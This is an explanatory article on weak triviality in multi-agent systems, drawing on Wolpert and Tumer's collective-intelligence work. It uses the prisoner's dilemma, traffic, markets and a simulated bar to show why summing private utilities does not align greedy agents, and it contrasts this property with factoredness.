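# Weak triviality and the tragedy of the commons: why summing private utilities does not align selfish agents

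## Agents, private utilities and a world utility

Weak triviality is a property of systems in which many agents act at once and someone judges the overall result. Roughly, a system is weakly trivial if a change that leaves no agent worse off never makes the overall result worse. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center introduced the term in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), a survey of ways to make large groups of learning programs serve a common goal. A designer can guarantee weak triviality by defining the common goal as the sum of what the individual agents pursue. But agents who each pursue their own part of that sum can still lower it, in some systems to its minimum. The subject draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the design of multi-agent systems in computer science.

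An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a driver, a firm, or a program that forwards data through a network. The actions of all the agents together produce an outcome. In a game played once, the outcome is the list of everyone's actions. Wolpert and Tumer use a more general notion of outcome, the complete history of the system, which they call a worldline.

Each agent *i* has a private utility, usually written g_i, a function that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Wolpert and Tumer also use the term "personal utilities" for mathematical stand-ins that let them analyse a system without first deciding what a computer program is "trying" to do. The difference seldom matters, so "private utility" refers to both below.

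The world utility, written G, is set from outside the system and ranks outcomes for the system as a whole. The agents need not know or care about it. *Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) gives the example of a human economy, where the agents are people pursuing personal rewards and an observer might use gross domestic product averaged over time as the world utility. Another observer could choose a different function and judge the same economic history differently.

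Morning traffic is a more familiar example. Each driver wants a short trip, so let g_i be minus the number of minutes that driver *i* spends on the road. The city's transport office wants low total travel time, so let G be minus the total minutes of all drivers. Then G = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n, but a driver can still raise her own utility while lowering G. Suppose that one driver leaves a side street for the main road. She saves four minutes but slows each of 2,000 other drivers by three seconds, a total of 100 minutes. Her private utility rises by 4 and the world utility falls by 96.

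This driver is a greedy agent in the technical sense that she picks the action that is best for her own private utility, given what the others do. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the word for agents that no external structure forces to cooperate. It implies no moral judgment, and a charity that pursues its own good cause without regard to anyone else's could be a greedy agent.

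### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The smallest system that shows the difficulty has two agents with two actions each. In the familiar story a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry with a substantive revision in October 2025, names the players Row and Column and their actions "cooperate" (stay silent) and "defect" (confess). Four payoffs describe the game: the temptation T for a lone defector, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the payoff S for a lone cooperator. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with the sum of the two private utilities as the world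 utility, the outcomes are these:

| Row's action | Column's action | Row's utility | Column's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning the best one whatever the other player does. The game is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for Column too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion, and need not guess how the other thinks.

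Most games have no dominant actions. For example, a driver's best road depends on which roads the other drivers take. Game theorists therefore use a weaker notion, the Nash equilibrium, which is an outcome in which no agent can raise its own utility by changing its action alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating lowers its utility from 1 to 0. It is the only one in the table, since either player can raise its utility from 3 to 5 by defecting from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator can raise its utility from 0 to 1 by defecting. A game may have several Nash equilibria, or none if each player must settle on a definite action. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may choose at random. A Nash equilibrium is a plausible forecast of play because nobody gains by departing from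 it if everyone expects it, but the players may still do badly.

Pareto dominance shows how badly the agents can do. One outcome Pareto dominates another if no agent is worse off in it and at least one is better off. Mutual cooperation Pareto dominates mutual defection because both players get 3 instead of 1. It does not dominate the two outcomes where only one player defects, because the defector gets 5 instead of 3. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome dominates it. In this game, every outcome is Pareto optimal except mutual defection, which is where greedy play ends.

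The equilibrium test compares outcomes that differ in one agent's action, using only that agent's utility. The Pareto test uses every agent's utility and compares any two outcomes, however many agents must change their actions to get from one to the other.

When both players cooperate, their payoffs sum to 6. If Row defects, Row gains 2 and Column loses 3, so the total drops to 5. If Column then defects too, Column gains 1 and Row loses 4, so the total drops to 2, the lowest in the table. Each defection benefits the player who makes it but lowers the total.

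The prediction that play ends at 2 holds for greedy agents who meet once. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who usually get credit for discovering the game, had two colleagues play it one hundred times in a row, and the two did not always defect. Nash commented at the time that this result did not affect the argument about a single round. In a long series, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, so the series is a different and larger game.

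### What adding utilities presupposes

The dilemma does not depend on adding payoffs, because every step of the argument compares two payoffs of the same player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the payoffs need no "interpersonal" significance and that only their order matters. If Row's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 were replaced with 80, 12, 11 and 2, both players would still defect and regret the result.

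Summing utilities requires more than knowing the order of each player's preferences. If we multiply all of Column's utilities by ten, Column's preferences stay the same and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But mutual cooperation now totals 33, Column's lone defection 50, mutual defection 11 and Row's lone defection 5. By this measure the best outcome is for Column to exploit Row, and greedy play no longer produces the lowest total. Adding utilities therefore involves choosing how much one unit of Row's utility counts against one unit of Column's. The zero point of each scale doesn't matter in the same way, because adding 100 to each of Column's utilities raises every total by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

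Even on an agreed scale, the sizes of the payoffs affect which outcome has the highest total. If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, lone defection would total 7 and mutual cooperation only 6. Some treatments of the prisoner's dilemma rule this out by also requiring R to be at least the average of T and S. The payoffs in the table meet this condition, since R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

Only the comparison between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is unaffected by such changes of scale. Mutual cooperation gives the higher sum for any positive weights on the two players' utilities, because both players prefer it. Weak triviality generalises this pattern.

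The designer of artificial agents chooses the scale of their utilities. Wolpert and Tumer contrast this designer with a regulator who writes antitrust law. The regulator has to add incentives to whatever people already want, whereas the designer controls the agents' entire "psychology" and can write their utility functions from scratch. The designer can stipulate that a unit of utility for one agent counts the same as a unit for another, but the agents' preferences do not determine this choice. In Wolpert and Tumer's framework, a utility function matters only for how it ranks outcomes, so doubling one agent's utilities would change the sum without changing that agent's preferences.

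With people, nobody has that authority, and economists have long disagreed about whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) describes three positions. Economists influenced by positivism, the view that science should confine itself to testable statements of fact, treated such comparisons as value judgements and excluded them from economic science. Others also considered them value judgements but accepted them as a basis for policy. A third group considered them part of scientific economics. Lionel Robbins promoted the first position more than most, yet in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in a 1997 collection, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

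The traffic example avoids the dispute only in part. Every driver's utility is measured in minutes, but a minute lost by an ambulance crew may matter far more than a minute lost by a shopper, and an office that adds up minutes has chosen to treat them alike. Greedy play is a problem however the dispute is resolved, because both prisoners are worse off at the equilibrium than they could have been. Seeing this doesn't require adding their utilities.

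### Where the question arose

Wolpert and Tumer approached these questions as engineers, with systems in mind such as constellations of communication satellites, power grids, chemical plants and packet-routing networks. Someone can state what each of these systems should achieve as a whole, but no central controller can run it, because the parts cannot all communicate with a centre or because the centre could not work out what each part should do. Engineers conventionally modelled the whole system in detail and then tuned the interactions of its components by hand. Wolpert and Tumer thought this took a lot of work and often produced brittle results.

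Their alternative relied on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A single learner controlling a large system would have far too many combinations of actions to search, but dividing the system among many learners would give each a manageable problem. Wolpert and Tumer called a large collection of such learners a "collective intelligence" if it had little or no central communication or control and a world utility that rates its possible histories. In a later chapter, Wolpert loosened the definition, treating size and decentralisation as common features of such systems but not requirements.

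Splitting the work among many learners, unlike giving it to one, means deciding which private utility each should get. Wolpert and Tumer took the world utility as given and looked for private utilities that would make it high when capable learners pursued them. They called this an inverse problem, because the designer has to work backwards from the behaviour he wants, while game theory and economics mostly work forwards from the players' utilities to the resulting behaviour. The danger is that the agents will "work at cross-purposes", each learning successfully while the world utility falls. This happens in the tragedy of the commons, where the users of a shared resource each take more than is good for all of them together.

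Dividing the world utility among the agents, so that their private utilities add up to it, does not ensure that selfish agents will raise it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer describe such a scheme for a simulated bar and call it the natural "naive" choice. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to attend, and a night is worth little in total if the bar is empty or overcrowded. The scheme splits each night's total equally among the agents who came, so the individual rewards add up exactly to the week's total. Every agent then pursues a share of the quantity that the designer wants to raise, and if all the shares grow, the total has to grow. But the utilities in the prisoner's dilemma also add up exactly to the world utility, and two greedy players there finish with a world utility of 2 out of a possible 6.

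## Weak triviality: the definition and what it guarantees

A designer choosing private utilities would like to check, before the agents start learning, whether the system has a feature that makes a high world utility likely once they learn. Wolpert and Tumer call such a feature a "salient characteristic", and weak triviality is the first one they consider. It formalizes the hope behind dividing the world utility into shares, which is that the total must grow if all the shares grow.

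The definition compares outcomes two at a time. Take any two outcomes x and y that the system's dynamics allow, and suppose that every agent's private utility is at least as high in x as in y:

g_i(x) ≥ g_i(y) for every agent i.

The system is weakly trivial if G(x) ≥ G(y) for every such pair. Because the dynamics rule out impossible histories, the definition never requires comparing mornings on which cars drive through one another. Wolpert and Tumer also mention a variant that compares only histories with the same past, so that x and y differ only from now on.

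They describe x as "Pareto dominating" y, but their condition is looser than the usual one because no agent has to be better off in x. If every agent has the same utility in x as in y, the condition holds in both directions, so G(x) ≥ G(y) and G(y) ≥ G(x), and the world utility must be the same in both.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how little the definition constrains the world utility. The game has four outcomes, which form six pairs. In five of these pairs, the two players prefer different outcomes, so the definition doesn't apply. In the sixth, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Any world utility that ranks mutual cooperation at least as high as mutual defection therefore makes the game weakly trivial, even if it gives lone defection a value of a thousand or minus a thousand.

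Pairs of outcomes that all agents rank the same way become rarer as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents independently had an equal chance of preferring either outcome, they would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^n, which is 1/2 for two agents and 1/512 for ten. Real preferences are not independent, since every driver dislikes a pile-up, but in a large system most changes will help some agents and hurt others.

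For the sum of private utilities, the proof takes one line. If G = g_1 + … + g_n, then

G(x) − G(y) = [g_1(x) − g_1(y)] + … + [g_n(x) − g_n(y)].

When every agent does at least as well in x as in y, each bracket is zero or positive, and so is their sum. Wolpert and Tumer note that this argument doesn't depend on the dynamics and holds even for outcomes the system could never reach. It also doesn't depend on how the agents affect one another, so every sum of private utilities passes the test, whether the agents help, ignore or ruin each other.

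### Which world utilities qualify

A system is weakly trivial exactly when G depends only on the list of private utilities and never falls when entries in that list rise. In symbols, G = F(g_1, …, g_n) for some non-decreasing function F, defined on the lists that the system can produce. The sum is one of many such functions.

One direction is immediate. If G has this form and no entry in the list is lower in x than in y, then F gives x a value at least as high as y's.

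For the other direction, suppose the system is weakly trivial. Two outcomes with the same list of private utilities have the same world utility, by the argument about ties above, so we can define F by assigning each list the world utility of any outcome that produces it. Now take two lists, the first at least as high as the second in every entry, and pick an outcome that produces each. Weak triviality implies that the first outcome's world utility is at least as high as the second's, so F is non-decreasing.

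Any weighted sum of the agents' utilities with non-negative weights qualifies as G. Multiplying Column's payoffs by ten in the prisoner's dilemma amounts to using weights of 1 and 10, so the game stays weakly trivial. The utility of the worst-off agent also qualifies, because raising one agent's utility can never lower the minimum. A single agent's utility and a constant qualify too.

A world utility can violate weak triviality in two ways. First, it may fall when one agent gains and no other loses. Suppose a designer who values equality sets G to the sum of two agents' utilities minus twice the gap between them. Utilities of 3 and 3 then give 6, but utilities of 5 and 3 give 8 − 4 = 4. Second, the world utility may depend on something no agent cares about. If the city's transport office counts exhaust fumes as well as minutes, two mornings with identical trip times for every driver can have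 different world utilities. Gross domestic product fails in the same way as a measure of an economy if two histories can leave everyone equally satisfied but differ in output.

### Maximum world utility and Pareto optimality

Wolpert and Tumer write that in a weakly trivial system, the maxima of G are Pareto-optimal for the agents' utilities, though a Pareto-optimal outcome need not maximise G.

The first half of this is true of the sum. Suppose x has the highest possible sum and some outcome y Pareto dominates it. Then at least one agent has a higher utility in y and none has a lower one, so y has a higher sum than x, a contradiction.

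In some weakly trivial systems, an outcome that maximises G is dominated by another outcome. If G is constant, for example, every outcome maximises it, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which mutual cooperation dominates. A less artificial example is a system in which G is the utility of the worst-off agent. Suppose it has two outcomes, one with utilities of 1 and 1 and the other with utilities of 1 and 5. The worst-off agent gets 1 in both, so both outcomes maximise G, but the second dominates the first.

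The claim needs the stronger condition that G is strictly higher for any outcome that Pareto dominates another. A weighted sum meets this condition if all its weights are positive. If some agent has a weight of zero, a gain for that agent alone leaves G unchanged, so an outcome can maximize G even when another would help that agent without hurting anyone else. Wolpert and Tumer may have meant strict increase, because elsewhere in the survey they make a similar claim about a world utility that is a "monotonically increasing" function of the agents' utilities.

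Every weakly trivial system with finitely many outcomes still has at least one maximum of G that is Pareto optimal. A search can find one by starting at any maximum and moving to an outcome that dominates the current one whenever such an outcome exists. G can't fall in a move, so each new outcome is also a maximum. Each move leaves some agent better off and none worse off, so the search never returns to an earlier outcome. Since there are finitely many outcomes, it must stop at one that no other outcome dominates.

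The second half of Wolpert and Tumer's statement, that a Pareto-optimal outcome may have a low world utility, matters more in practice. Suppose two agents share 100 litres of fuel, and each agent's utility is the square root of the litres it gets, so the first few litres are worth the most. Every division that uses all the fuel is Pareto optimal, because one agent can gain only if the other loses. An equal division gives each agent a utility of about 7.07, for a total of 14.14. Giving everything to one agent is also Pareto optimal, but the total is only 10, the lowest of any division that uses all the fuel.

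### Rush hour without traffic control

Wolpert and Tumer use unregulated car traffic to show how weak this property is. Each driver wants a quick trip and the world utility is the sum of the private ones, so the system is weakly trivial. But any driver on a rush-hour freeway without carpool lanes or metering lights (signals that let cars onto the freeway a few at a time) knows that traffic as a whole moves badly when all drivers pursue their own goals. Wolpert and Tumer add that changing the drivers' private utilities, for example by fining those who ignore the lights or misuse the lanes, would give far better results. They conclude that weak triviality provides "no assurances regarding world utility".

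Wolpert and Tumer rely on common experience here and give no traffic counts or model of the road. Common experience makes it plausible that unregulated traffic is slower than it needs to be. It doesn't show that total speed falls to its lowest possible value, although they introduce the example by stating that weakly trivial systems "can readily evolve to a world utility minimum".

The verdict is also slightly too strong if taken literally, because weak triviality does guarantee that a change that leaves nobody worse off cannot lower G. But greedy agents have no particular reason to make such changes. Wolpert and Tumer argue that no incentive acts on the system as a whole to replace one outcome with another that everyone prefers. Incentives act on each agent separately, and an agent may gain by doing something that hurts others. For example, no driver can switch the whole freeway to a metered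 flow, even if everyone would get home sooner.

### Agents with guaranteed minimum utilities

Wolpert and Tumer grant that weak triviality is sometimes useful, and they describe two situations in which it helps to keep the world utility up. In one of them, each agent has actions that guarantee it a certain minimum utility whatever the others do. The agents are risk-averse and choose actions of this kind. If agent i's guaranteed minimum is m_i and G is the sum, then

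G ≥ m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n.

For other weakly trivial systems, G is at least as high as in any possible outcome where no agent gets more than its minimum.

Risk-averse agents choose actions that guarantee them a minimum private utility. Weak triviality converts these minimums into a minimum for G, which can be no better than the guarantees it is based on. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates may get 0, while a player who defects gets at least 1. Two risk-averse players therefore both defect, and their guaranteed minimums sum to 2. It is correct that G is at least 2, but 2 is already the lowest total in the game.

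Wolpert and Tumer avoid this case by also assuming that each agent has a relatively large set of guaranteed values to choose from. Suppose a booking office offers each of 2,000 drivers a departure slot with a trip of at most 30 minutes. If every driver takes one, total travel time cannot exceed 1,000 hours. But to honour its offer, the office must limit the number of cars in each slot, and so limit how much drivers slow one another down. Wolpert and Tumer therefore recommend this only where enforcing the guarantees costs little and doesn't require too much central machinery.

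They also consider an extreme case in which no agent's utility depends on the other agents' choices, so each agent knows exactly what utility each of its actions will bring and can pick the best one. If all of them do, every agent has the highest utility it could ever have, so no outcome can dominate the result and no agent wants to change its action. The Nash equilibria and the Pareto-optimal outcomes are then the same. If the system is weakly trivial, the world utility G is also at its maximum, because no private utility could be higher. Wolpert and Tumer warn that in any less extreme case, G may end up far from its best value.

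### Markets in which no trader accepts a loss

The other favourable situation is a computational market, in which programs trade goods such as memory or processor time. Each agent owns a bundle of goods, and its private utility depends only on that bundle. Trading moves goods between agents without creating or destroying them, and the goods don't perish. The world utility is an increasing function of the private utilities, so the system is weakly trivial. Each agent accepts only trades that are certain to raise its utility.

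Suppose two agents trade under these rules. Both gain, since otherwise one would have refused. All the other agents keep the goods they had, so their utilities stay the same. Nobody is worse off, so by weak triviality G has not fallen. The same holds for every later trade, so G never drops below its starting value. This argument requires something like enforceable contracts, because an agent that hands over its goods and gets nothing back loses utility. It doesn't require the agents to be clever or far-sighted, or the market to reach an equilibrium.

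The right to refuse a losing trade protects the two traders, and bystanders are safe because their utilities depend only on their own goods. Suppose instead that one agent buys a noisy generator from another. The seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3, but a neighbour who can't sleep loses 8. Both traders agree to the deal, and the sum of utilities falls by 3. The system is still weakly trivial because the world utility G is still that sum, but the market no longer prevents trades that lower G.

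Some engineering problems fit the rules well enough for such markets to be practical. Wolpert and Tumer cite a scheme by Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater for controlling the temperature of a building, in which the controllers for different areas bid in an auction to buy or sell warm and cool air. The scheme distributed temperature equitably. Wolpert and Tumer also mention doubts about how well computational markets perform in practice, and note that it may be hard to express an arbitrary world utility as an increasing function of utilities that each depend only on one agent's own goods.

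Even where the rules hold, the market only keeps G from falling below its initial level, which may be low. If one agent starts with all 100 litres of fuel and the other has nothing to offer in exchange, no trade takes place. The total stays at 10, although an equal division would raise it to 14.14. A market's outcome depends on the agents' utilities and what they owned at the start, not on the designer's choice of G, so there is no reason to expect the market to reach the Pareto-optimal outcome that maximises G.

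An auction can show the same gap between efficiency and the designer's goal. If the highest bidder values a painting at 100 and the next at 60, the bidding stops at about 60 and the painting goes to the person who values it most. But a designer who wants to maximise the seller's revenue has missed up to 40. If the seller's private utility is revenue, then revenue is a weakly trivial world utility, because it is a weighted sum of private utilities with weight 1 for the seller and 0 for the bidders.

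A designer could try to correct the result by redistributing goods before trading begins. Under the second theorem of welfare economics, if the agents' preferences meet certain conditions, some initial distribution makes the market settle at the outcome that maximises G. Wolpert and Tumer raise two difficulties. First, someone at the centre has to work out and impose that distribution, which defeats the purpose of a decentralised system. Second, if agents trade in several rounds while prices are still changing, one of them may profit so much from an early trade at the wrong price that its utility exceeds what it would have at the maximum of G. It will then refuse every trade that would bring its utility back down, and although such refusals keep G from falling, here they also prevent the system from reaching that maximum.

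### The term in later work

In a second report from 1999, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer also discuss the idea without naming it. They consider requiring that any change that improves all the agents' utilities also improve the world utility. They say this "alternative desideratum" seems reasonable at first, but they reject it because systems that meet it can still "quickly evolve to a minimum of world utility". They cite simulations of the bar whose visitors share the nightly total equally, whereas the traffic example relies on experience.

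Their requirement differs slightly from weak triviality. It applies only when every agent strictly gains, and G must then strictly increase. A constant G is weakly trivial but fails this requirement, while the sum of private utilities satisfies both.

The term soon reappeared in work on computer networks. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, argue that private utilities are not necessarily "aligned" with the world utility G when G is their sum, though this might seem a reasonable definition of alignment. Such systems belong to the wider class of "weakly trivial" systems, in which greedy agents can cause a tragedy of the commons and "actually minimize G". They apply the term to a small network in which two routers each send a packet by the lowest-cost route for that packet. Almost the same passage appears in Wolpert and Tumer (2011), *Collective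 Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, which dates from 2002. Both papers use the term mainly to identify the mistake of assuming that a world utility is aligned with private utilities because it is their sum.

Wolpert and Tumer's first attempt at a replacement, in the survey, still compares two outcomes, but by each agent's "intelligence" instead of its utility. An agent's intelligence is the fraction of its possible actions that would have served it no better than the action it took, given what the others did. A capable greedy agent has an intelligence close to 1 even when its utility is low. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "coordinated" if G is at least as high in x as in y whenever every agent's intelligence is at least as high in x as in y.

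The prisoner's dilemma with a summed world utility is weakly trivial but not coordinated. At mutual defection both players have an intelligence of 1, because neither could have done better by cooperating. At mutual cooperation each has an intelligence of one half, because one of its two actions, defecting, would have served it better. Yet the summed utility is only 2 at mutual defection, compared with 6 at mutual cooperation. Unregulated traffic fails in the same way. If all drivers behaved as though there were metering lights, traffic as a whole would move better, but each driver would be passing up an advantage.

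Wolpert's *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (2003) also uses the survey's comparison of intelligences. It links Pareto superiority to the world utility G for factored systems. In a factored system, a change by one agent alone raises its private utility exactly when it raises G. Wolpert states that the link generally holds only if one compares the agents' intelligences, not their raw utilities.

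## Side effects and factoredness: why a sum does not align agents

The hope that selfish agents will raise a summed world utility rests on a short argument:

1. If every agent's private utility rises, the world utility G rises.
2. Each agent acts to raise its own private utility and is good at doing so.
3. So every agent's private utility rises.
4. So G rises.

Premise 1 holds for any sum, premise 2 only describes capable greedy agents, and step 4 follows from 1 and 3. The mistake is in step 3. An agent that picks its best action gets more than its other actions would have given it, given what the others do. It may still end up with less than it had before, because the others have also acted and their actions affect its utility.

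In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting but loses more when the other defects, so both fall from 3 to 1. The two players never gain at the same stage, so premise 1 never applies.

In this game, weak triviality restricts G on only one pair of outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A greedy player never compares these two, because it compares outcomes that differ only in its own action, and these differ in both players' actions.

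### Own gain and side effect

When G is the sum of the private utilities, the effect of one agent's action on G splits into two parts. If agent i's action is a number a_i, such as hours worked, then

dG/da_i = dg_i/da_i + Σ_{j≠i} dg_j/da_i.

The first term is the agent's own gain from doing slightly more. The second is the side effect on everybody else's utility, which economists call an externality. A greedy agent responds only to the first term, but G depends on both. The same split holds for actions that are not numbers, with differences in place of derivatives.

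Suppose two workshops share a wall. Running a machine for a_i hours a day gives workshop i a utility of 12a_i − a_i², and each hour of noise lowers the neighbour's utility by 4. So g_1 = 12a_1 − a_1² − 4a_2, and g_2 has the same form. The first owner's gain from running longer is 12 − 2a_1 per hour, which stays positive until six hours. The side effect on g_2 is always −4 per hour, so the total utility G changes at a rate of 8 − 2a_1 and rises only until four hours. Running longer therefore raises both g_1 and G up to four hours, but between four and six hours it raises g_1 while lowering G. Two greedy owners both stop at six hours with a utility of 12 each, although each would have 16 if they both stopped at four.

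At six hours an owner's own gain is zero, so dG/da_i equals the side effect. The same is true wherever greedy agents settle on actions they could have adjusted smoothly up or down. Unless the side effect is zero too, a small change by one agent would raise the sum. The side effect can also be positive, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbours' orchards. If he counts only the honey, he will keep too few hives.

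In their paper on data routing, Wolpert and Tumer separate the same two terms for a pair of routers. Router X sends a packet through A or B, and router Y sends one through B or C. Crossing a crowded router has a higher cost. If Y has chosen B, then X, using the usual shortest-path rule, compares the cost of A with its own packet's cost at B and ignores what its packet adds to Y's cost. Suppose the cost at A is 5, and the cost at B is 1 for a lone packet or 4 each for two. X picks B because 4 is less than 5, and the total cost for the two packets is 8. If X had picked A, the total would have been 6.

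Side effects can also fall on traffic that has not yet arrived. Wolpert and Tumer consider routers that minimise the total cost of all packets now in the network. This accounts for the harm these packets do to one another, but it can still give a poor average over time because the routers ignore the congestion they leave for later packets.

### Factored systems

To repair weak triviality, Wolpert and Tumer changed which outcomes the condition compares. A system is factored if any change by one agent alone raises its private utility exactly when it raises G. Write a_{−i} for the actions of all agents except i. Then for every agent i, every pair of actions a_i and b_i, and every a_{−i},

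g_i(a_i, a_{−i}) > g_i(b_i, a_{−i}) if and only if G(a_i, a_{−i}) > G(b_i, a_{−i}).

Swapping a_i and b_i gives the same rule for losses, so a change that leaves g_i unchanged must also leave G unchanged. In a system that evolves over time, the one agent changes at a single moment, and the consequences include the other agents' later reactions.

A summed world utility meets this condition if the side effect never cancels or outweighs the agent's own gain or loss. An action that raises the agent's utility by 5 and lowers the others' total utility by 3 is allowed, because the sum still rises by 2. If the agent is indifferent between two actions, the side effect of switching must be zero.

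The survey's Theorem 1 identifies all the private utilities that make a system factored for a given G. They are the ones that we can write as

g_i = Φ_i(a_{−i}, G),

where Φ_i is strictly increasing in G. Wolpert and Tumer also let Φ_i depend on the system's past, and they require its derivative with respect to G to be positive, which is slightly more than the argument needs.

If g_i has this form and the other agents keep their actions fixed, agent i can influence g_i only through G, and a higher G means a higher g_i, so the system is factored. Conversely, suppose the system is factored and the others keep their actions fixed. If two of agent i's actions give the same G, they must give the same g_i. So a_{−i} and G determine g_i, and we can define Φ_i(a_{−i}, G) as that value. It rises with G because the system is factored.

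The theorem leaves a designer a lot of freedom, because the other agents' actions can enter Φ_i in any way. For example, the designer can set agent i's utility to G minus any quantity that agent i cannot influence. Wolpert and Tumer call such utilities difference utilities in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, and they recommend one of them, the "wonderful life utility". The scale of the private utilities doesn't matter either, so doubling one agent's utility cannot change whether a system is factored for a G that the designer has already chosen.

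Game theorists would call G an ordinal potential for the agents' game, meaning that whenever any one agent alone changes its action, G rises or falls with that agent's utility. *Efficient routing of multiple vehicles with no communications* uses the word "aligned" for this property, following a definition by Arslan and Shamma.

In a factored system, g_i and G rank agent i's actions in the same order, so the agent's intelligence is the same whether we measure it by g_i or by G. Giving the agent a more capable learning program then improves G, as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

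A designer who could have either factoredness or coordination (the survey's condition on the agents' intelligences) should prefer coordination. At a Nash equilibrium every agent has an intelligence of 1, the highest possible, so every equilibrium of a coordinated system maximises G. But few systems will satisfy such a strong condition. Wolpert and Tumer omit the mathematics of coordination for lack of space and build on factoredness, which Theorem 1 shows how to achieve.

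### Independence from weak triviality

A weakly trivial system is not necessarily factored. In a prisoner's dilemma where world utility is the sum of the players' utilities, a player who gains by switching moves always lowers world utility, so the game is anti-factored.

A factored system need not be weakly trivial either. Suppose two agents each choose action 0 or 1, and G is 1 if both play 0, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Each agent's private utility is G, minus 5 if the other agent plays 0.

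| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | G | g_1 | g_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent's penalty depends only on what the other agent does, so the private utilities have the form in Theorem 1 and the system is factored. Each agent gains 0.5 by playing 0 instead of 1, whatever the other does, so both play 0 and G reaches its maximum of 1. But if both played 1, each would have a utility of 0 instead of −4, and G would be at its minimum. Weak triviality would require G to be at least as high there as when both play 0.

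These private utilities form another prisoner's dilemma, where 0 means confessing and 1 means staying silent. The payoffs are 0.5 for a lone confessor, 0 for mutual silence, −4 for mutual confession and −4.5 for a lone silent prisoner, which is the order a prisoner's dilemma requires. The world utility is the share of prisoners who confess, which is what the prosecutor wants, and the game serves that goal very well. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge in the survey that an agent in a factored system can have "arbitrarily adverse effects" on the others' private utilities. The system would still be factored if the penalty were 500 instead of 5.

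No choice of world utility G can make the prisoner's dilemma both weakly trivial and factored. Starting from mutual cooperation, Row gains by defecting, and Column then gains by defecting too. If the system is factored, G must rise at both steps, so it is higher at mutual defection than at mutual cooperation. But weak triviality requires G to be higher at mutual cooperation, because both players prefer it to mutual defection.

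The same reasoning applies to larger systems. Suppose agents can move one at a time from x to y, each gaining by its own move, but every agent is worse off in y than in x. Then no common goal G makes the system both factored and weakly trivial, so a designer who wants both properties has to change what the agents pursue or what they can do.

### Two ways of dividing the same total

Some sums align the agents. If each of n agents gets G/n as its private utility, the utilities add up to G, so the system is weakly trivial. It is also factored, since G/n is a strictly increasing function of G. When an agent's action changes its own share, every other agent's share changes by the same amount, so the total side effect is n − 1 times the agent's own gain or loss and has the same sign.

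The simulated bar, with 168 agents and seven nights, shows how much the outcome depends on the way a night's value is divided. Wolpert and colleagues made a night with x visitors worth x·e^(−x/6) in total, which is highest at six visitors. Splitting this equally gives each visitor e^(−x/6), so a visitor's reward falls as the night gets busier. Greedy agents therefore look for the emptiest night and end up spread evenly, with about 24 on each night, for a weekly total of about 3.1.

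The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total reward of about 13.2. This arrangement is unstable under the nightly split, because an agent that leaves the crowded night for one with six visitors raises its own reward from almost nothing to 0.31. Those six visitors lose 0.34 between them, so the total falls by about 0.03. The other agents on the crowded night have the same reason to move, and the total keeps falling as they do.

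The experimenters compared this split with a team game, in which every agent's reward is the whole of G, which ranks outcomes exactly as G/n does. After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the average world reward was 3.25 with the nightly split and 6.01 in the team game. The team game was still improving at that point, so the gap understates the difference in incentives. The team game took about 6,500 weeks to reach the optimum because each agent's effect on G is hard to detect among the effects of 167 others. Performance under the nightly split worsened over time.

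Both schemes divide all of G among the agents. Under the nightly split, an agent can increase its own reward while G falls, because part of its gain comes from the other visitors' rewards. Under G/n, an agent can increase its reward only by increasing G.

Wolpert and Tumer compare a factored system to a company that gives its employees stock options, so that what is good for an employee is also good for the company. The analogy can fail because employees have other interests. Suppose 1,000 employees share the profits equally, and one of them could raise profits by 1,000 through extra work that would take up evenings she values at 100. If G counts both profits and lost evenings, the extra work would raise G by 900, but she would gain 1 and lose 100. The private utilities still add up to G, yet the system is not factored, because her utility includes her lost evenings as well as her share of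 the profits. An equal split aligns programs whose entire utility the designer writes, but people have interests of their own, which a small share of the total may not outweigh.

### Poor equilibria in factored systems

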